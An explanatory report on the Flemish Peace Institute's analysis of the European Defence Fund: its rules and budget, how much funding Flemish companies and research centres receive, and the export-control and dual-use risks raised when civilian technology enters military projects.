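# The Flemish Peace Institute on the European Defence Fund and EU military research funding

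## What is the European Defence Fund, and why does a Flemish peace institute study it?

The European Defence Fund (EDF) is a European Union programme that pays companies and research bodies from several countries to research and develop military technology together. It runs from 2021 to 2027 and has a budget of about 8 billion euros. The Flemish Peace Institute is an independent research body attached to the parliament of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. Its researchers study which Flemish companies join the Fund's projects and whether the Flemish authorities can still tell where the resulting technology ends up.

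### From civilian to military research

For decades the EU paid for civilian research only. Defence stayed national, and so did the defence industry, whose only real customers are governments. *De defensiegerelateerde industrie in Vlaanderen* (Cops and Viaene, 2022), the Institute's main study of the sector, traces how this changed. At the end of 2007 the European Commission launched a package of laws meant to turn the national arms markets into a common one. But governments continued to distrust an EU role in defence until Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and Donald Trump won the American presidency in 2016. That same year, EU leaders adopted a Global Strategy that tied Europe's "strategic autonomy", its ability to act without depending on others, to a competitive European defence industry.

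Two pilot programmes came next. The Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR) paid for 18 research projects from calls held between 2017 and 2019. The European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP) paid for the later stage, developing military products, and supported 40 projects from its 2019 and 2020 calls. The Fund has covered both research and development since 2021. Strictly speaking, PADR ended civilian-only funding and the Fund changed the scale, although Cops and Viaene date the break to the Fund itself.

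The combined cost of the two pilots is unclear. In *Vlaamse defensiegerelateerde sector*, the Institute's update of the 2022 study, Cops and Vandevoorde (2025) put it at about 500 million euros. But they also write that Belgian companies received 14.7 million, or 5.2% of the total budget, which implies a total of roughly 283 million. Perhaps the percentage covers only the projects for which they had data. Either way, the 500 million is best read as an order of magnitude.

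### The budget and the rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 establishing the European Defence Fund* (2021), in its version of December 2025, sets the Fund's budget at 9.453 billion euros. This includes 1.5 billion that an amendment of February 2024 added for the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, an EU scheme that steers money towards critical technologies. Without that addition, the budget would be 7.953 billion, close to the familiar figure of 8 billion. One third of the full budget (3.151 billion) is for research and two thirds (6.302 billion) for development, and the Commission may shift up to 20% between them. Cops and Viaene put research funding at about 3.5 billion out of 8, a larger share than the regulation provides.

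"Research" here means work that seeks new knowledge and focuses exclusively on defence applications. "Development" covers new or upgraded military products up to and including certification, but not their production, so the Fund does not buy weapons. Between 4% and 8% of the money must go to disruptive technologies, those that could radically change how militaries conduct operations.

Applicants must have their seat, their top management and the facilities they use for the project in the EU or in an associated country. The associated countries are Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein and, under the amended text of December 2025, Ukraine. A company controlled from outside these countries, such as the Belgian subsidiary of an American group, can take part only if its host government approves guarantees. The guarantees must ensure that the foreign owner cannot obstruct the work, see sensitive information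 or take the results abroad without that government's consent.

The Institute's 2022 report misstates the minimum size of a consortium, the group that carries out a project together. Cops and Viaene write that a project must involve companies or research institutions from at least two member states. Under the European Union's Regulation, the minimum is three organisations from three different member states or associated countries. The number two appears in a test of independence in the same article of the Regulation, which requires that at least three of the partners, from at least two countries, do not control one another or share an owner. Projects on disruptive technologies and feasibility studies are exempt from the whole requirement, so a single company can apply for those.

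How much of the bill the Fund pays depends on how close the work is to a finished product.

| Activity | Maximum share of eligible costs |
|---|---|
| Research, studies and design | 100% |
| Building a system prototype | 20% |
| Testing, qualification and certification | 80% |

Development projects can earn bonuses of up to 35 percentage points in total for involving smaller companies or for belonging to PESCO, the framework in which member states run joint defence projects. A consortium that builds a prototype for 10 million euros can expect 2 million from the Fund, or 5.5 million with the maximum bonus. It has to show that governments or the companies themselves will cover the rest. The Fund can pay for a speculative idea in full, but from the prototype stage onwards it requires documents from national authorities showing that at least two states intend to buy the product or use the technology.

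Each year the Commission sets the topics in a work programme and holds competitive calls for proposals. The first calls, in 2021, offered 1.2 billion euros across 37 topics, and Cops and Viaene count 1,100 companies that took part. Proposals go through an ethics screening, and the Fund is not allowed to support certain lethal autonomous weapons.

According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation as regards defence readiness and facilitating defence investments* (2026), the member states' representatives confirmed a deal with the European Parliament on 17 June 2026 to amend the Fund's Regulation. The main changes, according to Agence Europe's *Defence omnibus European Parliament and EU Council agree on simplification*, are a clearer list of award criteria that prioritises excellence and quality, less paperwork for small companies, and higher funding rates for a further type of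 joint armament programme. The EU is also preparing AGILE, a separate programme for quick defence innovation. The Council of the EU's *Regulation on establishing the Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026) records that the member states' representatives endorsed its compromise text on 22 July 2026.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on establishing the European Competitiveness Fund* (July 2025) would end the EDF as a separate fund after 2027 and make military research a specific programme within a much broader fund for European industry. Cops and Vandevoorde cite 131 billion euros for defence in the Commission's first budget proposal for 2028-2034 (130 billion in their conclusion) and expect a steep rise in EU money for military innovation. They are probably right that it will rise, but the 131 billion is not a research budget, so it is not directly comparable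 with the Fund's 8 billion.

### How large a change, and is it a good one?

Cops and Viaene compare the Fund with national budgets. In 2020 the member states spent about 7.6 billion euros on military research and development. France spent 5.6 billion of that and Germany 1.3 billion, together over 90%, while all the others combined spent about 0.7 billion. Sixteen countries spent less than 20 million each, including Belgium, which spent 11.5 million. The Fund's budget of about 1 billion a year makes the EU the third-largest funder of military research and development in the Union.

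The ranking may not last, since it compares the Fund with budgets from before the full-scale war in Ukraine. Cops and Vandevoorde note that Belgium alone now plans to spend 3.7 billion euros on military research and development between 2025 and 2033. For smaller countries, the Fund's size relative to their own spending mattered more than the ranking, and one year of the Fund was worth almost ninety times what Belgium itself spent in 2020.

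Supporters of the Fund argue that European defence development is too fragmented. Each country that develops its own vehicle or radar pays the full development cost and then builds only a small number, and the resulting equipment often doesn't work with that of other countries. The Fund's legal objectives are to reduce duplication, increase production runs and promote common standards. The figures in Cops and Viaene support the supporters' view of the problem. Of the 7.6 billion that member states spent in 2020, only 143 million, under 2%, went to joint projects.

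The other argument for the fund is that Europe underinvests in military research, but the evidence for this is weaker. European states spent 10.6 billion euros on military research and development in 2006 and 8.8 billion in 2014, while the American federal budget for 2016 set aside 76 billion dollars. The spending gap is real, but it does not show how much research Europe needs for its own defence. The 2020 figure is not directly comparable with the earlier European ones, because the United Kingdom, a large spender, had left the EU by then.

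One objection to the Fund is that it may fuel an arms race, because research that one side regards as catching up looks like a threat to the other, which responds in kind. Another is that public money is finite. The Institute has voiced both concerns, though about rising military spending in general, not about the Fund. In *Friction*, the Institute's annual report for 2025, the chair of the board, Björn Rzoska, speaks of "a veritable international arms race". The director, Nils Duquet, calls it legitimate to ask whether the money for extra defence budgets will come from diplomacy, education and social policy. Yet Duquet also writes that scaling up Europe's defence capabilities is justified and necessary. The Institute demands open debate about military spending and parliamentary control over it, but does not oppose such spending as such.

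The objection about exports is more specific to the Fund, and harder to answer. The European Union's Regulation includes a project's contribution to new market opportunities "across the Union and beyond" among its award criteria, so the prospect of sales outside Europe can count in an applicant's favour. The companies own what they develop. They must notify the Commission before they transfer ownership of results to a country outside the scheme, and may have to repay the grant if the transfer harms EU security interests. But the Regulation leaves export policy for the finished product entirely to the member states, so the EU helps to pay for a technology without gaining any say over which armies buy it. Some member states control exports more strictly than others. In the Flemish Peace Institute's annual report, Duquet points out that many EU countries still export heavily to Middle Eastern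 states with questionable records, over the protests of more cautious members.

### Why Flanders has a stake

In Belgium, the regions hold most of this national power over exports. Cops and Viaene describe how this came about. Flemish and Walloon parties (Wallonia is the French-speaking south, home of the gunmaker FN Herstal) had quarrelled over arms exports since the late 1980s. In 2002 the federal government approved the delivery of 5,500 FN Herstal machine guns to the army of Nepal. A minister, Magda Aelvoet, lost her post in the row that followed. It also emerged that Germany had refused a similar delivery and that Belgium had broken European agreements by not consulting Germany. In August 2003 a special law gave the regions control of trade in military and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The federal level kept control only of direct imports and exports by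 the army and the police.

When a Flemish company wants to export a military product developed from an EDF project to a buyer outside Europe, the Flemish Government decides on the licence. The same government subsidises industrial research and, since 2018, has been able to subsidise military research too. It therefore has an interest in the success of the companies whose exports it must approve or refuse.

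The Flemish Parliament set up the Flemish Peace Institute in 2004, the year after the transfer of powers. Its tasks are to provide thorough analysis, to inform and organise public debate, and to press for measures that promote peace and prevent violence. According to the Institute, the political parties, the employers and unions in the Social and Economic Council of Flanders, the universities and the peace movement all nominate board members, and the board chooses a few more itself. A Scientific Council, made up of the board's vice-chair, the director and eight outside specialists, assesses the quality of the research. The Institute publishes both research reports and advisory notes with recommendations for parliament and government. The reports appear under the researchers' own names, so a finding in one is not automatically the Institute's position.

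### What the Institute has published

Most of the Institute's findings on EU military research funding are in two texts. Diederik Cops and Elias Viaene published the first in June 2022, as part of a line of research into control over the end use of military goods, meaning what a product is finally used for and by whom. Cops and Cedric Vandevoorde followed with a shorter analysis, dated September 2025 and published that November. Both are studies of Flemish industry, and the Fund is one of several subjects they cover. They continue a series that began with surveys in 2006 and 2011, before the EU paid for any military research.

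Several other publications of 2025, all on the list in the Flemish Peace Institute's annual report, touch on the same questions:

- *Human rights due diligence in the global defence industry* (January), by Boris Verbrugge, Didier Verbruggen and Hans Merket, on what arms makers can learn from the way mining, diamond and technology companies check for abuses.
- An advisory note for the federal parliament (January) on cooperation between Belgium's governments in defence innovation.
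- *Innovation & dual-use in the eye of the storm* (February), by John Pearson, with an advisory note on dual-use policy.
- *Funding the arms industry* (March), by Cops, on why banks hesitate to lend to arms companies. It deals with private money, not EU grants.
- An advisory note on the Flemish Defence Plan (November), the regional government's programme of support for the sector.

The institute has five researchers and a director, and Cops is an author of both main texts, so its knowledge of the Fund depends heavily on one person's work. This matters less because anyone can check the central figures against public records. Cops and Vandevoorde took the amounts for each company from the EU's funding portal.

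## How much of the money reaches Flemish companies and research centres?

Flemish companies and research centres received about 47 million euros from the Fund's first three annual calls (2021 to 2023), roughly 1.5% of the money. That figure comes from Cops and Vandevoorde, who counted Flemish partners in the EU's public project data. For the two pilot programmes, the main source is Cops and Viaene, who combined public records with interviews but give only totals for whole projects. Readers can check both against a count from outside the Institute, in VARIO's *Mapping Vlaams defensie innovatie-ecosysteem en gewijzigde beleidskaders* (2024). VARIO is the council that advises the Flemish government and parliament on innovation.

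### The pilots

Cops and Viaene found a single Flemish company in the 18 research projects of PADR: Luciad, one of 43 partners in its consortium. VARIO lists three PADR projects with Flemish partners, on unmanned systems at sea, the detection of explosive devices with artificial intelligence, and an electromagnetic railgun. The list does not name the partners, so the reason for the difference is unclear. VARIO may have counted the Von Karman Institute, a research centre for fluid dynamics that it treats as Flemish elsewhere in its report.

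Flemish partners did better in EDIDP, with a place in five of the 40 projects.

| Project | Purpose | EU contribution (million euros) | Flemish partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LynkEUs | Precision strikes from the ground beyond the line of sight | 6.4 | Xenics |
| iMUGS | Multipurpose unmanned ground vehicle | 30.6 | dotOcean, Sol.one |
| ODIN's EYE | Early warning of ballistic missiles | 7.5 | OIP Sensor Systems |
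| GEODE | Military receivers for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system | 44 | Antwerp Space |
| MIRICLE | Detecting and countering sea mines | 9 | dotOcean, ECA Robotics Belgium, Flanders Marine Institute |

VARIO adds a sixth project, MUSHER, on combat helicopters. The Institute's count is better here because, as Cops and Viaene explain in a footnote, the Flemish partner had left the consortium. That partner, Moeyersons, was to help build a mobile command centre.

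The EU paid 97.5 million euros towards these five projects, but most of that went to partners elsewhere. According to Cops and Vandevoorde, Flemish companies received 9.4 million euros from the two pilots together, out of 14.7 million for Belgium. They call this 70% of the Belgian share, but 9.4 million is 64% of 14.7 million.

MIRICLE also shows one way Flemish organisations get into European defence projects. After the Belgian and Dutch navies ordered twelve new minehunters, the builders set up a research centre in Belgium that brought in dotOcean and the Flanders Marine Institute. Both then joined MIRICLE, which also deals with minehunting. Cops and Viaene cite this as an example of how closely European projects can follow Belgian defence purchases.

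### The Fund's first three calls

For the Fund itself, Cops and Vandevoorde could see what each partner received.

| Region | Projects 2021 | Projects 2022 | Projects 2023 | Total projects | EU funding (million euros) | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders | 8 | 9 | 14 | 31 | 47.0 | 1.5% |
| Brussels | 11 | 6 | 12 | 29 | 22.4 | 0.7% |
| Wallonia | 9 | 6 | 7 | 22 | 28.1 | 0.9% |

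A project with partners from two regions appears in both rows, so the project counts do not add up to a Belgian total. The 31 Flemish projects are about a fifth of all those funded. Flemish partners were present in 13% of funded projects in 2021, 22% in 2022 and 23% in 2023, based on the annual totals in a policy brief by Fiott (2026) (61, 41 and 61 projects). Nearly all the growth in this share came between the first call and the second.

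Funding for Flanders, by contrast, fell from 15.5 million euros in 2021 to 9.3 million in 2022, then rose to 22.2 million in 2023. Wallonia received the most in 2021, with 17.3 million euros, half of it for one company, John Cockerill, in one project. It then received 5.4 million in each of the next two years. With sums this small, a single grant can change how the regions rank. The Flemish total is also slightly too low, because the portal did not yet show amounts for two small 2023 projects with Flemish partners, each with a total budget of 3 to 6 million euros.

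VARIO lists the same 31 projects. For 2021 and 2022, it reports 24.5 million euros for Flanders, compared with 24.8 million in Cops and Vandevoorde, and both give 58.6 million for Belgium. Both took their amounts from the same EU portal, so the match confirms the counting but can't reveal errors in the portal's data.

The totals depend more on which organisations count as Flemish. Exail Robotics has its staff and production in Flanders but its registered office in Wallonia. Cops and Vandevoorde count it as Flemish, which seems sensible for a study of where the work happens. VARIO treats the Von Karman Institute as Flemish but acknowledges that it could count as a federal body. Each received more than 5 million euros. If Exail Robotics were counted under Wallonia and the Von Karman Institute under neither region, Flanders would have 36.5 million euros and Wallonia 33.3 million, and the Flemish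 lead would shrink from 19 million to about 3 million.

### Who receives it

Cops and Vandevoorde list 24 Flemish recipients. The six largest are:

- dotOcean, 6.0 million euros
- Space Applications Services, 5.5 million
- Von Karman Institute, 5.3 million
- Exail Robotics, 5.2 million
- Xenics, 4.9 million
- ST Engineering iDirect, 3.8 million

Together they received 30.7 million euros, or 65% of the Flemish total. The other 18 shared about 16 million, less than 0.9 million each on average.

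A grant of a given size also matters more to a small company than to a large one. dotOcean had 35 employees in 2024, up from 15 in 2020, so 6 million euros over three calls is a large sum for it. ST Engineering iDirect has 276 employees and an annual turnover of about 86 million euros, and could presumably do without its 3.8 million.

Five research bodies received about 20% of the money. More than half of that went to the Von Karman Institute, followed by the Flanders Marine Institute (2.3 million), Ghent University (0.8 million), the technology institute VITO (0.6 million) and the university KU Leuven (0.5 million). This is a real change from 2022, when Cops and Viaene called the involvement of Flemish research institutions very limited and identified only the Flanders Marine Institute.

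Taking part in one project seems to help with joining later ones. VARIO points to three subjects on which one project with Flemish partners led to another: explosive devices, sea mines, and medical countermeasures. Work on two of the three began under the pilot programmes.

### Recipients with owners outside the EU

Two of the 24 recipients belong to groups from outside Europe. The Israeli arms company Elbit Systems has owned OIP Sensor Systems outright since 2003. ST Engineering, from Singapore, bought Newtec in Sint-Niklaas for 250 million euros in 2019, and the company now carries the ST Engineering name. The Flemish government's investment company held 26% of Newtec until the sale. OIP received about 0.6 million euros from the Fund, and the two companies together account for 9% of the Flemish total.

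Both therefore fall under the Fund's rule that a company controlled from outside the scheme needs guarantees approved by its host government. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) defines control as the ability to exercise a decisive influence, directly or through other companies.

For OIP, this means Elbit may not obstruct the work, see sensitive information or take the results abroad without Belgium's approval. OIP must keep ownership of the results after the project ends, and the people involved need security clearance where appropriate. Belgium can ask for further conditions. The Commission then informs the committee of member states that oversees the Fund.

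Both companies received grants, so Belgium should have approved guarantees for both. Cops and Vandevoorde do not discuss these guarantees or who owns either company. This is a gap, because their institute is so concerned with where technology ends up, and the guarantees are the main barrier to a foreign owner obtaining a project's results. None of the conditions in the guarantees concerns profits, so the owner may still collect them.

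ScioTeq, which received about 1 million euros, has belonged since 2021 to OpenGate Capital, a French-American investment firm. Whether ScioTeq needs guarantees depends on who actually controls that firm. Antwerp Space's ownership by the German space company OHB does not require guarantees, because Germany is in the EU.

Cops and Viaene found few large international arms groups among the owners of Flemish companies, many of which are still family businesses. Foreign ownership plays a larger role in Belgium as a whole. In *The Belgian Economic Potential in the Industry of Defence and Security*, Kegels, Du Bois and Buts (2025) mapped 892 companies and institutions that supply the defence sector. The Belgian-owned ones made up 72% of the total but provided only 43% of the jobs.

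### Partners abroad and partners at home

Cops and Vandevoorde calculated how much of each region's EDF money was tied to projects shared with each partner country. France comes first for Flanders, followed by Germany, Italy, Spain and Estonia. Walloon companies depend more heavily on French partners, and otherwise work mostly with Spanish, Finnish, Swedish and Greek ones. France's lead is weak evidence of a Flemish preference, because French organisations coordinated a third of all projects in the first two calls, according to VARIO, so almost any participant will encounter them.

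Cops and Vandevoorde also looked at DEFRA, the Belgian federal programme for defence research. Flemish partners took part in 19 of the 27 projects from its 2021-2024 calls, compared with 18 for Brussels and 10 for Wallonia. Much of the Brussels figure comes from the Royal Military Academy, which is in 14 projects. Most of the 29 Flemish participants were new to defence, among them universities and small technology companies. Only three projects had both Flemish and Walloon partners.

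DEFRA is mainly a competition among Belgians, so the Flemish presence in 70% of its projects is not directly comparable with the 20% for the EDF. It shows that Flemish organisations want to do military research and can win grants for it at home, but it is weaker evidence of their chances of joining a consortium with a French or German leader. DEFRA is also much smaller. Its four calls were worth 28.2 million euros for all regions together, less than Flanders alone received from three EDF calls. DEFRA does not publish amounts per participant, so the Flemish share of that money is unknown.

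The Flemish government's own grants were smaller again. In 2023 and 2024 it gave 2 million euros to four companies for mainly military projects.

### Are the worries about access unfounded?

Cops and Vandevoorde conclude from all this that the concern sometimes voiced about Flemish companies' access to European consortia "appears unfounded". They do not say whose concern it is, but an example in Cops and Viaene helps illustrate it. OCAS, a steel research centre, told them that it wanted to do more defence research but depended on large defence companies being willing to include it in their consortia.

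Flemish organisations can get EU defence funding. They took part in 31 projects in three years, which is a good number for a region with few large arms makers, and many of the recipients are newcomers.

Flemish partners take part in a fifth of the projects, but this figure overstates Flemish involvement because it counts every project equally, however little of the work they do. In AIDEDex, a project on detecting explosives, the Flemish partner received 34% of the EU money, by VARIO's figures. In EICACS, on air combat, the Flemish share was 0.2%, or 130,000 euros. Two Flemish partners in RESILIENCE, a medical project, received nothing from its 2022 grant.

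Flemish partners took part in 20% of the projects but received 1.5% of the money, mainly because each project's funding is split among many participants. The roughly 92 projects of the first two calls had 1,596 participations, about 17 per project. A region with one average partner in every fifth project would therefore get a little over 1% of the money. Flanders had 1.3% of the participations and 1.5% of the money in those two years, so its partners received slightly more than the average participant. This counts against the idea that consortia include Flemish companies only as token partners.

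Cops and Vandevoorde give no benchmark for judging whether 1.5% is a lot. It matches Flanders' share of the EU population, roughly 6.8 million of 450 million people, but is somewhat below its share of the EU economy, which is nearer 2%. Neither comparison is ideal, because the fund pays an industry concentrated in a few countries. France, Germany, Italy and Spain received about 65% of the money in the first two calls.

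Kegels and colleagues use a more relevant measure, comparing what each country received from the Fund and its precursors with what it invests in defence. Belgium ranks fourth, though this slightly overstates its success, since a country that invests little needs less EU money to rank high. They also found that the grants matched Belgian priorities poorly. Cyber defence, one of the federal government's top two priorities, ranked only eleventh among the fields in which Belgium received money. They give no separate ranking for Flanders.

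The weakest point in the Institute's conclusion is that it rests only on winners. The portal's list of funded projects omits companies that no consortium would accept and those whose consortium lost. The 2024 call drew 298 proposals, according to defence-industry.eu's *Record interest in European Defence Fund as 298 proposals compete*, and 62 of them won funding. A year later the Commission received 410 and selected 57, according to its factsheet *EDF 2025 Call Results*. The success rate fell from about one in five to one in seven. Without knowing how many of the losing proposals had Flemish partners, nobody can say whether Flemish applicants do better or worse than others. OCAS, for example, is not among the 24 recipients, though there may be reasons for this other than exclusion.

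National funding can be another hurdle, because states have to share the costs of development projects. Belga News Agency's *32 Belgian companies involved in European defence projects* put the Belgian defence ministry's contribution to an earlier round at more than 3 million euros. By late 2024 the Flemish innovation agency had co-financed only one company in a European defence project, under EDIDP, and had two EDF applications pending, according to VARIO. The Flemish government still wants to improve access, and Van Paesschen (2025), in *Vlaamse Innovatie- en Industriestrategie voor Veiligheid en Defensie (VISD)*, sets out its plan to steer companies towards the Fund and other European programmes.

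There is therefore good evidence that Flemish companies can join consortia, but not that they can do so without difficulty. Leading a consortium is harder still. Flemish organisations coordinated two of the projects from the first two calls, and no Belgian organisation appears among the coordinators in the 2025 call. Fiott notes that the coordinator has usually devised the project, so the role brings influence over the technology as well as prestige.

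Belgian participation has kept growing. Fiott counts 43 Belgian organisations in the projects of the 2025 call, which puts the country sixth in the EU, ahead of Sweden and Poland, and lists Belgium among the few member states whose participation rose every year from 2021. The grants were widely spread, and only Thales Belgium took part in more than two of the 2025 projects. However, these figures cover all of Belgium and count organisations rather than euros. The Institute's own count stops at the 2023 call, and no Flemish breakdown of the 2024 or 2025 results could be found.

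## What risks does the Institute see when civilian technology enters military projects?

Many of the Flemish organisations that receive European defence funding come from the civilian market. The Flemish Peace Institute does not object to their taking part, but its researchers worry that a company that has never sold to an army may not know when it needs an export licence. They also worry that its technology may end up, years later, in a weapon sold to a buyer nobody could have identified at the start.

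### Why defence programmes look for civilian firms

Cops and Viaene began their 2022 argument by describing how the flow of technology from the military to civilian companies had reversed. During the Cold War, armies paid for research and companies later found civilian uses for the results. Since the 1990s, electronics, imaging and software have become more important in weapons, and civilian companies now produce most of the innovation in these fields. Cops and Viaene cite Dutch and Spanish studies of companies that develop a technology for themselves and adapt it for the military only if there is demand.

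A defence ministry that wants such technology has to find the companies that make it. Cops and Vandevoorde describe this "spin-in" of civilian inventions as a deliberate aim of both the EDF and the Belgian federal research programme. DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence innovation, has the same aim, and its priorities include artificial intelligence (AI), quantum technology, autonomy, biotechnology and space. Flemish innovation policy already concentrates on digital technology, AI, robotics and biotechnology, so the defence programmes target the kind of company that Flanders supports for civilian reasons. Epic Blue, a small Leuven company that grew out of the chip research centre imec, is an early example. It uses AI to turn location and sensor data into a live digital picture of operations in the field, and it won a European Defence Agency innovation prize in 2019.

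Cops and Viaene do not measure how much military technology has civilian origins, and the share surely differs by field. Early warning against ballistic missiles, for example, was not developed for civilian customers. The argument that military technology has civilian origins is plausible for sensors and control software, where several Flemish firms are strong, and it fits the many start-ups and universities among the newer Flemish participants.

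The Fund also reserves 4% to 8% of its budget, roughly 380 to 760 million euros over seven years, for disruptive technologies, the most speculative work it supports. Companies can apply for this money without partners, so it suits start-ups that have no contacts among the large arms makers. Cops and Viaene define such technologies much as the Fund's rules do, but add that they should mature within the next couple of decades. Both definitions rest on a forecast, so officials have to judge an idea's military promise before anyone knows what will come of it.

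No Institute position on this reserved share could be found. The Institute's concerns do not depend on it, because civilian firms also take part in the projects that receive the remaining 92% or more of the budget.

### What a small firm gains: the example of iMUGS

According to Cops and Viaene, military funders accept a high risk of failure, so a small company can develop its civilian technology further with public money and test it under very demanding conditions. It can then use what it has learned on the much larger civilian market. Established suppliers benefit in the same way. For example, SABCA Limburg developed a production technique for parts of the A400M military transport aircraft and now uses it for the Airbus A350 airliner.

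iMUGS, a project to develop a multipurpose unmanned ground vehicle, shows how this works for start-ups. It cost 32.6 million euros, of which the EU paid 30.6 million, or 94%, through the pilot programme EDIDP. The Estonian company Milrem Robotics led the consortium and used its own THeMIS, a tracked robot that can carry supplies or weapons, as the base vehicle. Two small Flemish companies took part, dotOcean and Sol.one. dotOcean, from Bruges, mainly writes software that lets vessels steer themselves, so the project gave it a chance to work on land as well.

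European projects of this kind made up as much as half of the turnover of such companies in 2022. Cops and Viaene reported that the companies expected this share to fall sharply because they saw more uses for their technology on the civilian market. It is unclear whether it has fallen. Cops and Vandevoorde still put dotOcean's defence share at 50% in 2024, but only because they assume the 2022 percentages have not changed. The company has since won a further 6 million euros from the Fund, which suggests that defence is still a large part of its business.

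The Institute's account of iMUGS covers the budget and the Flemish partners, but not how much the vehicle could do without an operator. This omission matters for the Institute's argument because "unmanned" can mean either that a soldier steers the vehicle by remote control or that it finds its own way. Software that guides a robot to a wounded soldier can also move a machine gun into position, and the company that writes the software does not decide how an army will use it.

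### Losing sight of the end user

Cops and Viaene warn that newcomers to the defence sector have little experience with export law and may break it without knowing. Their description of defence supply chains makes this credible, although they give no count of violations. They cite a study of a British armoured vehicle with 200 direct suppliers, each of which had an average of 18 suppliers, which in turn had an average of seven each. If no company appears twice, the third level alone had more than 25,000 firms. Some companies at the second and third levels did not know that they were working on a military project.

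A company joining a research project also has no buyer to assess, because the finished product is years away and sales to countries outside the project are even further off. The A400M, for example, already had its first customers when the programme started in 2000, but Malaysia joined them only in 2005, and Kazakhstan and Indonesia in 2021.

It is hard to stop supplying parts for a joint military project once a questionable buyer appears. Military systems often stay in service for 40 years or more, and the other countries in the project count on a steady supply of parts. Refusing a delivery could leave friendly armies without spares, which gives the Flemish Government a reason to approve one it might otherwise have stopped.

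Suppliers also depend on the large manufacturers that assemble the finished weapon for information about who will buy it. These manufacturers do not name the final customer when they invite bids for a part, and they are unwilling to give suppliers any say in who the customers are. Some share information later. ASCO, which makes aircraft parts, told the Institute that it regularly receives fact sheets on the actual buyers, and the display makers ScioTeq and Treality said they know the end user in most cases. But these are experienced suppliers, and a start-up with a single research contract is probably in a weaker position to ask.

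In its advice on the 2022 arms trade, the Institute also warned that power over exports could shift from small regions to the large member states where these manufacturers are based (Vlaams Vredesinstituut, 2023). If a Flemish sensor goes into a French vehicle, France decides who may buy the vehicle. In the next year's advice, the Institute described European defence cooperation as a serious challenge to the premises of Flemish export policy (Vlaams Vredesinstituut, 2024).

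### When does a civilian product become a military one?

Officials can refuse an export only if it needs a licence. Under the Flemish Arms Trade Decree of 2012, the law in force when the Institute examined the question, whether a product needed one depended largely on whether the maker had specially designed or modified it for military use. A separate EU list covers dual-use goods, and companies can normally export products that fall under neither regime without a licence.

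The phrase sounds clear, but Cops and Viaene found that Flemish suppliers almost always adapt their products to the customer's wishes, and that the need for a licence does not follow from how much they adapt:

- Aircraft parts nearly always need a licence, even the tiny plastic bushings that DuPont makes in Mechelen for military jet engines.
- ScioTeq's displays for the refuelling station of a military tanker aircraft did not need one, because similar displays could also work in demanding civilian settings.
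- The diesel engines that ABC Engines built for the new Belgian and Dutch minehunters did not need one for delivery to the French shipyard, according to the company, although strict limits on vibration had forced it to do a great deal of extra engineering.

Much of the technology that defence programmes now seek began as civilian technology, so it could go uncontrolled if a possible civilian use is enough to exempt a product.

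The Institute's main example of what can go wrong involves display screens made by Barco, a company from Kortrijk. Citing a Russian video, Cops and Viaene found that the Pantsir-S1, a Russian air-defence system, contains these screens. According to Belga's *How Flemish components possibly ended up in Russian military hardware in Ukraine*, the Institute believes that Pantsir systems with the screens may be in use in Ukraine. Barco has since sold its defence and aviation division, which now operates as ScioTeq. The company's management told journalists that it had delivered the screens before the EU imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014 and had had no contact with Russia since. A ScioTeq representative said that the screens had not needed an arms export licence because Barco had not developed them specifically for military use.

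The case shows that a product the rules treat as harmless can still end up in a weapon. EU law lets governments require a licence for an unlisted product if they suspect a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, but Russia was not under one at the time. The case is weaker evidence that stricter rules would have kept the product out of a weapon. A licence requirement would have given the Flemish authorities a chance to refuse, but before 2014 they might well have approved the export. Cops (2023) found in *Dual-use* that China and Russia were the main destinations for the dual-use exports that Flanders licensed between 2013 and 2022.

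The screens also had no connection to EU research money. The products of EDF projects may be easier to classify, because the Fund pays only for defence work, so a company can hardly claim afterwards that it developed them for civilians. Classification remains difficult for the civilian technology a company brings into a project, and for civilian products it later improves with what it learned there.

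The Vlaams Vredesinstituut's *Advies over de uitdagingen voor het dualusebeleid* (January 2025), an advisory note on dual-use policy, recommends that the Flemish Government define "specially designed" in line with other member states, so that companies know in advance which research projects count as military. A consortium may have partners in ten countries, and if each country defines the term differently, the same component needs a licence in one and not in another.

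### Who should do the checking?

These legal problems arise from what Cops and Viaene call the dual-use dilemma, in which the same research can bring scientific and social progress and also help someone build a weapon. They argue that the EU and national governments promote the opportunities of dual-use research but give much less attention to its risks.

This charge is partly right, especially about innovation policy, where the new programmes come with budgets and participation targets. It is less fair to export control. In their 2024 agreement, the Flemish coalition parties acknowledged that controls must be broader and promised an office to help universities and companies protect sensitive knowledge. The authorities have also become stricter about Russia. They refused eleven individual licences for dual-use goods in 2024, seven because the goods might be diverted to Russia, according to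 Belga's *Flanders blocked seven export licences in 2024 over fears of diversion* (2025), which reports on an analysis by the Institute.

In its 2025 note, the Flemish Peace Institute goes further and describes the traditional approach, which relies on a list of sensitive goods and an official who checks each export, as completely outdated. Russia, Iran and North Korea have built drones and missiles with commercial parts that anyone can buy, and "everything seems to be becoming dual-use". The Institute therefore thinks companies and research centres should do more of the checking themselves, because longer lists would not solve the problem and the government cannot do all the checking alone.

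Due diligence means that a company looks for ways others could misuse its products or knowledge and acts on what it finds. The law already requires some of this. Exporters of certain surveillance technology must check whether a buyer might use it for repression, and the sanctions against Russia oblige companies to watch for diversion. In its research on due diligence in the defence sector, the Institute found an international trend towards holding companies themselves responsible for harm in their value chain. It based part of its 2023 advice on this research.

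The difficulty is that this gives more responsibility to the same newcomers who, according to the Institute, know little about export control. Companies also have an interest in making the sale. The Institute recognises the first problem and proposes several remedies:

- The authorities should keep track of which organisations join EDF, DIANA and federal defence projects, and offer them specific guidance.
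- Small companies should get help in setting up internal checks, along with lists of warning signs for screening customers and partners.
- Universities should set up or strengthen their own ethics committees.
- Flanders should be able to impose administrative penalties for some violations. At present it depends on criminal enforcement under federal customs law, which is slower.

The penalties would partly solve the second problem. The note also warns companies that joining a defence project makes them a target for anyone who wants their knowledge, a risk a small firm may not have considered when applying for the grant.

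### How Flanders opened its own subsidies to military research

While the Institute was asking for better controls, the Flemish Government was removing limits on its own support for military research.

| Period | Subsidies for military research | Ethics check |
|---|---|---|
| 1994-2018 | None for projects leading to weapons | Not needed for excluded projects |
| 2018-2025 (Muyters directive) | Allowed, except for firearms, artillery, munitions and certain chemical weapons | By a regional committee, if no other body had done one |
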